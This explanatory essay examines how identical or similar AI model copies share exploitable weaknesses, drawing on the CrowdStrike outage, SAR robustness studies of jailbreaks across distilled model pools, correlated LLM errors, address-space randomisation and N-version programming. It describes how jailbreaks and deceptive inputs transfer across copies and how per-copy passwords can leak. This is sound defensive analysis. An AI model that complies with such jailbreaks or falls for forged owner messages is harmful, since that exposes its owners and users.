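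The crash affected only Windows computers that had Falcon version 7.11 or later and received the file before CrowdStrike withdrew it, 78 minutes after release. Older versions of Falcon did not have the faulty check, and CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024) explains that Macs and Linux machines do not use the file. Some computers were off or offline at the time, and MCNC's status guide, *CrowdStrike Dashboard Visibility into Impacted Windows Hosts* (2024), also has a category for computers that were online but never received the file.

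Some of these differences would have protected a computer for much longer than others. A Mac would not have crashed however often CrowdStrike sent the file. A Windows laptop that happened to be in a closed bag had the same flaw as the computers that crashed, and would probably have crashed too if CrowdStrike had sent the file again that afternoon.

The affected computers had different owners, documents, hardware and programs, but they were all vulnerable to the same fault because they all ran Falcon. By CrowdStrike's account, a computer with the new file crashed the next time Windows notified Falcon of a certain routine event, so probably nearly all the computers that received the file crashed.

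The crash was an accident, not an exploit, but it shows how quickly one file can affect millions of copies when their owner sends it to all of them at once. Before the crash, CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but neither precaution applied to these smaller files. The company now sends them to a small group first and waits to see what happens.

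### Trading agents that read the same false commentary

Falcon follows fixed rules, and its failure involved no deception. The closest evidence on one message misleading many copies of a language model comes from a simulated stock market in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026). In each simulation, trading agents that all ran the same model made up part or all of the market, and any remaining traders bought and sold at random. The agents could see a correct estimate of the share's fair value.

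When the agents also read ordinary market commentary, every order they placed pushed the price towards the fair value. The researchers then gave all of them the same false commentary, claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With agents doing all the trading, the price deviated from its fair value five to seven times as much as in the baseline. The error grew as the agents' share of the market increased.

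The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures do not measure what proportion of agents believed the commentary, since a deceived agent would still be right to sell whenever the price was too high. But the same commentary misled all three models, so mixing them in one market would probably not have prevented the errors.

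### Counting the inputs an attacker needs

It would help to have a scale that runs from exact copies to models with nothing in common. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose one. They take a pool of models and ask how many different inputs an attacker would need to compromise a chosen share of it. Systemic adversarial robustness, or SAR, is

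SAR = k / M

where M is the number of models and k is the smallest number of distinct inputs that together compromise at least the chosen share.

Suppose a pool contains six models. One input compromises models 1, 2 and 3, a second compromises models 3, 4 and 5, and a third compromises only model 6. An attacker needs all three inputs to compromise the whole pool, so its SAR is 3/6, or 0.5. If the attacker needs to compromise only five of the six models, two inputs are enough, and the SAR is 2/6, or about 0.33.

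If the M models are identical and deterministic (the same input always produces the same output), any input that compromises one compromises them all. If such an input exists, k is 1 and the pool scores 1/M. This is the lowest possible score for a pool of that size, because an attacker needs at least one input. Eight vulnerable copies therefore score 0.125, and a thousand score 0.001.

The highest score, 1, can mean that each model needs a different input. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also assign a score of 1 when no set of inputs reaches the chosen share, so a very varied pool and a very secure one can get the same score. A pool with a low score may still be hard to exploit because, like the wary copies described earlier, its members may share only one weakness that is very hard to find.

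The models have to be deterministic, so the researchers turned off random word choice when they tested language models. Repeating a failed input therefore could not help an attacker, and the score measures only lasting differences between models.

Finding the true minimum would mean searching through an enormous number of combinations, so the researchers looked for an input that compromised as many models as possible, set those models aside and repeated the search on the rest. This can overestimate the number of inputs needed. Even if each search found the best possible input, the total for eight models could in principle be about three times the true minimum. A search may also miss inputs that would work, so the pools may be more uniform than their scores suggest.

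### Classifiers that differ only in their starting values

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on small programs that read handwritten digits. They built three pools of 20 programs each. In the least varied pool, every program had the same design and learned from the same images in the same order. Only the random starting values of the weights differed. These programs are close counterparts to the members of a biological clone.

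In the second pool, the researchers also varied the training images and other details of training. In the third, they added differences in design. They then altered test images slightly and counted a program as compromised if the alteration changed its answer.

The third pool scored much higher than the other two when the researchers allowed only very small alterations, and it still scored highest when they allowed larger ones. Differences in starting values, or even in training images, gave a pool much less protection than differences in design. Some of the third pool's advantage may have come from having more accurate programs, which identified 99.2% of ordinary digits correctly, compared with 98.0% in the least varied pool.

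The researchers did not test 20 copies of one program, but the score for that case follows from its definition. Whenever an alteration could fool the program, 20 exact copies would score 1/20, or 0.05. In the least varied pool, any score above 0.05 comes from the different starting values.

In a second test, the researchers trained the 20 most varied programs on 240,000 more images, all labelled by a single "teacher" program. Afterwards, an attacker needed far fewer altered images to fool 85% of the pool, although each program on its own was about as hard to fool as before. Learning from the same teacher had made the programs' weaknesses more similar, even though their designs and weights still differed.

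### Language models with the same teacher

AI developers often train a new model on the answers of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. To test whether this has the same effect on language models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used two pools of models, one with eight models from five developers and one with six models, five of them from the Qwen family. They trained every model on answers from DeepSeek-R1 and then on answers from Claude Opus 4.6. At each stage they tried to get the models to comply with 100 harmful requests, and a separate AI model judged the responses.

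The table shows the average number of inputs they needed to compromise every model in a pool.

| | Eight-model pool | Six-model pool |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 5.408 | 3.258 |
| After training on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 4.072 | 3.072 |
| After further training on Claude Opus 4.6's answers | 3.824 | 1.728 |
| Exact copies with a common flaw (by definition) | 1 | 1 |

The number fell by 29% in the eight-model pool and by 47% in the six-model pool. The drop in the six-model pool closed about two-thirds of the gap between the original figure and the figure for exact copies. To compromise only half of those six models, an attacker needed 1.2 inputs on average before the training and 1.0 after it, so by that test the pool had become almost as uniform as six copies of one model.

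Training on DeepSeek-R1's answers had the larger effect in the eight-model pool, while training on Claude Opus 4.6's had the larger effect in the six-model pool, so neither teacher was consistently worse.

Part of the decline may simply occur because further training can make a model refuse less, whichever teacher is used, and a model that refuses less is easier to include in any attack. In a third pool of ten small models, the score for compromising 85% of the pool fell by 15.0% during training on DeepSeek-R1's answers, almost three times the 5.3% fall in the models' individual resistance. Researchers could separate the two causes more cleanly by giving each model a different teacher and comparing the results.

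### Wrong answers that rival models share

The models in these pools were mostly small ones that anyone can download. Evidence on a wider range of models, including those from the largest AI companies, comes mainly from studies of ordinary mistakes, with no attacker involved. These studies test whether models that different teams built separately tend to fail on the same things.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. In a set of 71 models, the average rate was 60%, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, tested mostly on questions with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in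 more than 99.8% of such cases, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Later studies found the same pattern in other subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. As a result, a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but wrong answers too often won the vote.

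*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between two human forecasters. The correlations between the models were about as high when the researchers left out questions whose answers might have been in the training data.

Different models seem able to share a mistake even when each gives its answer consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got the same six questions wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, each usually repeated it when asked again. With so few questions, some of the overlap could be coincidence.

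In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) compared repeated runs of the same model with runs of different models. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 downloadable models to 529 questions that call for a rough estimate, such as the number of bricks in a city. They measured each error in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too large had an error of 1. The errors of two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.906 across the questions, even though the model chose its words partly at random. For runs of two different models, the correlation was 0.591.

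### Does capability or provider predict shared errors?

The evidence is mixed on whether buying models from different companies gives an owner models with different weaknesses. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points in the larger set and 2 points in the smaller one. When 20 models rated job applicants' résumés, sharing a company made no clear difference. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not distinguish pairs of models from the same family from other pairs.

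Ross and colleagues studied the question with seven models and 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between the share's price and its fair value, then measured how similar the remaining behaviour was in each of the 21 pairs of models. Coming from the same company did not significantly predict this similarity, but general capability did, with more capable pairs behaving more alike.

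Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after allowing for company, design and size. Ross and colleagues suggest that capable models may learn the same patterns from overlapping data, or that training on human preferences may push them towards the same kinds of answer. If the trend continues, separately built models could become less useful for checking one another's answers as they improve.

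In the trading scenarios, the average behaviour of even a very large mixed group would have had a variance of 0.010, about half the variance of a single model (0.021). By the correlation formula given earlier, this implies an average correlation of nearly 0.5.

### Hard questions or shared faults?

Two AI models can make the same mistakes simply because some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that studies of AI models often overlook this. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent and every question were equally hard, both would be wrong on 9% of the questions. But if 30% of the questions are too hard for every model and the rest are easy, both will be wrong on 30%, even with no special connection between them.

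Jo and colleagues reanalysed data much like those of Kim and colleagues, using a standard formula from exam research:

P = Φ(aθ + d)

P is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, d is higher for easier questions, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ converts the result into a probability. Including d removed most of the apparent correlation between models and turned some strongly positive correlations slightly negative.

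Jo and colleagues' second experiment complicates this, because the measured correlation depended on which models they included. The formula estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, it attributed the models' shared mistakes to hard questions, leaving almost no correlation. As they added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible formula of this kind can explain away any pattern of shared errors.

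In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how different 38 models were by compressing their writing. If two texts share many patterns, a compression program can store them together in little more space than one of them needs. The researchers then compared the models' mistakes on ten sets of test questions. To partly allow for hard questions, they estimated from other models how strongly each question draws models to the same wrong answer. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance, shared errors averaged 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.086, still above chance, among the least similar.

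An owner worried about exploits faces much the same problem whether instances fail together because a question is hard for every model or because they share a fault. In either case, a message that would deceive any language model will deceive all the owner's instances. Adjusting for difficulty can hide much of this shared failure. When Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted a model's average error on each question, the remaining errors of its separate runs had almost no correlation, so even copies of one model would look independent by that measure.

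If a trick works because of a quirk in one model's training, replacing some of the copies with a different model should help, but if it works on nearly every model, the owner would need a different kind of protection.

### How much the last step to identity adds

Models can fail together without being identical. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, 30 runs of the same model were equivalent to about 1.10 independent estimates, and 30 different models to only about 1.65. Almost all the benefit of having 30 estimators was therefore lost even when the models were different.

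The difference between exact copies and related models can be larger for exploits. Even after training on the same two teachers, the eight-model pool needed an average of 3.8 inputs, compared with one for exact copies. In the jailbreak test on rounded weights described earlier, 30% of the prompts that worked on a small Llama model failed on its 4-bit version, even though the two files came from the same training. All the prompts that worked on the original would also have worked on an exact copy with the same context and random word choice switched off.

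This matters most to an attacker who practices in private. Testing an exploit on a related model can only indicate that it might work on the target, although testing it on several related models improves the odds of success.

None of these studies compared the effects of the same exploits on exact copies of a large language model, models trained from the same recipe with different seeds, and separately built models. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues came closest, but their models that differed only by seed were digit readers with a single hidden layer. A language model has far more weights in which small initial differences could grow, but also far more training data, which could push models with different seeds towards the same behaviour. It is hard to guess which effect would be stronger.

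The studies of correlated errors also do not test whether models fall for the same deceptions. Two models that make the same mistake about Colombian law might respond differently to a forged email, since an exam question is not designed to deceive them. The tests of exploits used models without the long-term memories and separate instructions that instances acquire in ordinary use. A fuller experiment would train 20 language models from the same recipe with different random seeds, then compare them with 20 copies of one of those models, first with empty memories and then after months of separate work.

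## Giving copies different weaknesses on purpose

The argument that exact copies are worse off than clones assumes that nothing replaces the variation they lack. Software engineers have looked for a replacement for decades, because they had millions of exact copies of the same programs to protect long before language models existed.

### More than one operating system

By one count, Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software (the kind that runs on people's own computers) sold in the United States in 2002. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Pfleeger, Schneier and four other security specialists argued that this put everyone at risk. They wrote that the worms Nimda and Slammer had spread so fast because attacking the next computer took little guesswork. Spare computers protect well against random breakdowns but not against a worm, because the spares have the same flaw. The specialists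 recommended using more than one operating system, as farmers grow more than one crop.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which published the report, had already warned about software monopolies during the antitrust case against Microsoft, so it was not neutral. But the point about spare computers holds no matter who makes the dominant system. The comparison with farming predates the report. In *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, Geer thinks the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use the word "monoculture" this way, at a workshop in 1997.

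Adding a second operating system divides computers into only two groups, and a single worm can still spread through either group. According to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Microsoft announced in March 2006 that it would make copies of Windows differ from one another by adding "code-scrambling diversity" to the upcoming Vista version.

### Shuffling addresses in memory

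Address-space randomisation is one way to make copies of the same program differ. A running program keeps its code, data and libraries (collections of ready-made functions) at numbered places in memory called addresses. Suppose one of those functions runs any command it receives and sits at address 5,000 in every copy. As described earlier, the program also never checks the length of a name, so part of an overlong name overwrites the stored address that the program will go to next. If an attacker makes that part read 5,000 and adds a command, the program runs the command, and the same message works on every copy.

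Address-space randomisation shifts each main area of the program's memory by a random amount whenever the program starts. The function may be at 5,700 in one copy and 9,200 in another. The attacker's message still sends both copies to address 5,000, where there is nothing useful, and they will probably crash. Every copy still has the flaw, but an exploit built for one layout fails on almost all the others.

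Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tested how much protection this gives. They attacked a web server on a 32-bit computer, where the library could be in any of 65,536 positions. Each message contained a guess at the address of a function that makes a program pause. A wrong guess crashed the part of the server handling the message, and the server started a replacement with the same layout. The right guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds. Because the whole library moves as one block, that address was enough to calculate all the others in the library. Over ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average and 810 at most.

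Choosing a new layout after every wrong guess only about doubles the attacker's work. If there are N positions and the layout stays the same, the attacker never has to try a position twice and needs (N + 1)/2 guesses on average. If the layout changes every time, the attacker needs N on average. Changing the layout is more useful against leaks. Some programs have a second flaw that reveals an address, and the attacker can use that address instead of guessing, but only until the layout changes.

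Adding more possible memory positions helps far more. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit computers to have at least 2⁴⁰ of them. At the speed of their attack, an average search would take more than a century and crash the server about 550 billion times. Even a temporary difference can therefore protect a copy if each attack attempt is unlikely enough to succeed.

Address-space randomisation only stops exploits that need an address. It does nothing against an attacker who logs in with the factory password.

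### Twenty-seven programs with shared mistakes

A more ambitious approach, called N-version programming, is meant to give each version of a program different flaws. Several teams write the program separately from the same specification, the versions run together, and the computer accepts the majority's answer. The promised reliability depends on the assumption that programs written independently also fail independently.

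Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar signals whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. After each version had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

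Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 127. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of all the faults were in two or more programs. The shared faults that the researchers first examined all involved programs from both universities, so the students had not simply picked up the same habits from the same teachers. The problem itself seems to have led people into the same mistakes. For example, each program had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the angle between the other two is then either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. One program failed 231 tests because of this, and another failed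 37 of the same tests.

Writing the programs separately did help. About four-fifths of the individual failures happened on tests that every other program passed, although one unreliable program accounts for many of these. That is reassuring if inputs arrive at random, as they did here, but an attacker would look for the two tests that eight programs failed.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small program and might not apply to others. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that versions fail independently when failures must be extremely rare.

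People have recently returned to the idea because language models can write many versions of a program, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Versions written by copies of the same model may share even more faults than the students' programs did.

### Five ways to vary a mind

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for what happens when AI agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. An owner has at least five options for avoiding this without switching to a different model design.

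| Method | What differs between copies | Does the difference last? | Exploits it may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words | The wording of each reply | No | Those that only sometimes work |
| Random changes to the input | The text that reaches the model | Only if each copy keeps its own rule | Those that depend on exact wording |
| Separate memories | What each copy knows | Yes | Those that conflict with a memory |
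| Separate fine-tuning | Some or all of the weights | Yes | Those that depend on the altered weights |
| Retraining from new seeds | Almost all the weights | Yes | Those that depend on accidents of training |

Random word choice affects only a minority of a model's decisions to refuse or comply. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often language models switched between refusing and complying when given the same harmful request repeatedly. The average rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. The switches came from borderline requests, where an attacker can usually get past a refusal by trying again.

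A program can also alter each message before it reaches the model. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) surveys defences that replace words with synonyms, split the text into tokens differently, or delete pieces one at a time and check whether what remains is safe. Random changes often break jailbreaks that depend on an exact string of odd characters, but a jailbreak that tells the model a lie in plain English should still work after a few words are replaced with synonyms. Like address-space randomisation, these changes leave the flaw in place but make it harder to exploit.

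An owner can easily give copies different memories. When researchers swapped agents' memories in the 2026 experiment described earlier, the agents' behaviour followed the memories, so different memories might also change which lies an agent believes. The owner could also give each instance its own password and tell it to ignore any message that claims to come from the owner but lacks that password. Anyone posing as the owner to a thousand instances would then need a thousand passwords.

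Like addresses, passwords can leak if somebody tricks an instance into repeating its instructions. An ordinary program that checks the password before the message reaches the model would be harder to trick. But a password does not help if the instance believes a lie from somebody who never claimed to be its owner.

### Should an owner switch off the randomness?

*The Instability of Safety* recommends temperature 0 when safety is critical, because the model's behaviour is most stable there. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue almost the opposite. Suppose a model refuses a certain message at temperature 0 but gives a harmful answer 1% of the time when its answers are sampled randomly. A tester who uses only temperature 0 will record the message as safe. Sixteen random answers would include at least one harmful one about 15% of the time. Joshi and colleagues add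 that an exploit found against a deterministic model works reliably.

Their point about testing is sound, but it does not determine how an owner should run the copies. If the copies in use are also deterministic, they will refuse that exact message just as they did in the test. But a small change in the message or in a copy's context could make the harmful answer the most likely one. Testing with randomness switched on can warn the owner of this risk, even if the owner then switches randomness off to run the copies.

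Predictable replies can help either the attacker or the owner. Suppose a copy refuses a request if its reply starts with "Sorry" and complies if it starts with "Certainly", and an attacker sends one message to 1,000 copies. If "Certainly" has a 10% probability, random sampling loses about 100 copies and temperature 0 loses none. If it has a 60% probability, random sampling loses about 600 and temperature 0 loses all 1,000. An attacker who has tested messages beforehand will choose the second kind. Random sampling then leaves about 400 copies that refused, which gives the owner a chance to notice the attack before the attacker tries them again.

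### Different weights for each copy

*SoK* (2026), another survey of defences, distinguishes screening a model's input from updating its weights so that the model itself resists malicious instructions. Developers normally make such an update once and copy the result. An owner could instead update each copy separately, so that the copies have different weak points.

Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, imagined a company that sells an image-classifying model to several buyers. One buyer searches their own copy for images that fool it, then uses them against another buyer's copy. In a test with traffic signs, 6.5% of these attacks carried over when the researchers trained each copy with different randomness, and 0.5% did when they edited each copy's weights directly to give it different weak points.

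*Post-breach Recovery* (2022) describes a way to prepare for the theft of a model. The owner trains several versions of the model on the same task but adds a different set of unrelated images to each version's training data, which gives the versions different weaknesses. If an attacker steals one version, the owner can switch to another.

The attackers' different aims may explain why the 6.5% figure seems inconsistent with the result for the digit readers described earlier, where new starting values gave a pool of programs little protection. Zhang and Xu's attacker searched for images that fooled one copy, while Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues looked for images that fooled as many programs as possible. Variation that stops an exploit made for one copy may not stop one made for all of them.

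It is also uncertain how well results from traffic signs apply to deception. A slightly altered picture of a sign has more in common with a jailbreak made of odd characters than with a false story, which may work because of something every version learned about the world.

### What new seeds can and cannot fix

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies a mathematical version of this problem. A developer uses one set of training data to produce k models, each accurate on its own. The question is how likely all k are to be wrong about the same input.

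Whether retraining a model from a new random seed helps depends on where its mistakes come from. If most seeds lead to the right answer and the model was trained from an unlucky one, a new seed will probably help. But if the training data include no examples of a certain scam, changing the seed won't add any, and every model may miss that scam.

For mistakes caused by unlucky seeds, Cohen and colleagues prove a reassuring result about replicable training methods. With such a method, a given seed nearly always leads to the same answer even if the developer collects fresh data. Let ρ be the largest chance that the answers differ, and let q be the chance that a single model gets the input wrong, which must be below one half. For at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible data sets, the chance that all k models are wrong is at most

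(2q + √ρ)^k.

If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, then for at least 90% of data sets, five models trained from different seeds will all be wrong at most 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, of the time. Five exact copies of one model would all be wrong 5% of the time on average.

Consistency makes models fail separately. If the answer hardly depends on the data, most mistakes must come from a few bad seeds, and five new seeds are unlikely to all be bad.

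Gaps in the data are harder to fix. If a scam makes up one in 1,000 of the cases from which the developer draws examples, a set of 1,000 examples will miss it 37% of the time. Reducing that to 1% takes about 4,600 examples, however many seeds the developer tries. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this need for more data is unavoidable.

They also argue that two weaker models, each trained on a different half of the data, are often less likely to fail together than two copies of one model trained on all of it. An owner worried about losing every copy at once might therefore accept templates that are each a little easier to fool.

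Fine-tuning many models from one base model brings back shared mistakes. Suppose one training run in ten produces a base model that treats a certain lie as true, and fine-tuning never corrects it. There would be a 10% chance that ten models fine-tuned from the same base all make this mistake, compared with one in ten billion if each had its own independently trained base. Separate bases may not be enough if the models then learn from a shared teacher, because doing so made the language models tested earlier easier to exploit together.

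These proofs cover programs that give yes-or-no answers to inputs that no attacker has chosen. It is unclear whether training a large language model is replicable in the required sense. Cohen and colleagues also count a joint failure only when all k models are wrong, but an owner with five templates would also want to avoid losing four. Because training a large model is very expensive, an owner would probably use only a few seeds and make many copies from each. Any exploit that worked on a template would then work on all its copies.

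### Variation in the right place

Most mutations in a biological clone don't affect its defences, but the shuffling of immune receptor genes changes them directly. Owners of digital minds could imitate either process.

New random seeds are more like mutations, because they change a model without regard to which weights make it accept a particular false claim, though they change far more of the model than mutations change of a banana's genome. Address-space randomisation and separate passwords are more like receptor shuffling, because they vary what the attacker has to know. In Zhang and Xu's experiment, 13 times as many attacks carried over with new training randomness as with edits aimed at the weak points, which suggests how much the choice of target can matter.

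Targeted variation can also do harm. An owner would have to check that each altered copy still worked, just as the body has to weed out immune cells that would attack it. Shacham and colleagues mention that even randomised addresses make programs harder to debug and support.

An exploit can also bypass the part that varies, as the virus that disabled CRISPR did in the bacteria. The designers of address-space randomisation knew what to shuffle because a whole family of exploits had to find an address. Deceptions may not share a step like that. Many depend on a false claim about who is speaking, and passwords can help with those. But the false market commentary that misled the trading agents did not need to be presented as a message from their owner, and it is hard to see what an owner could shuffle to stop every lie of that kind.
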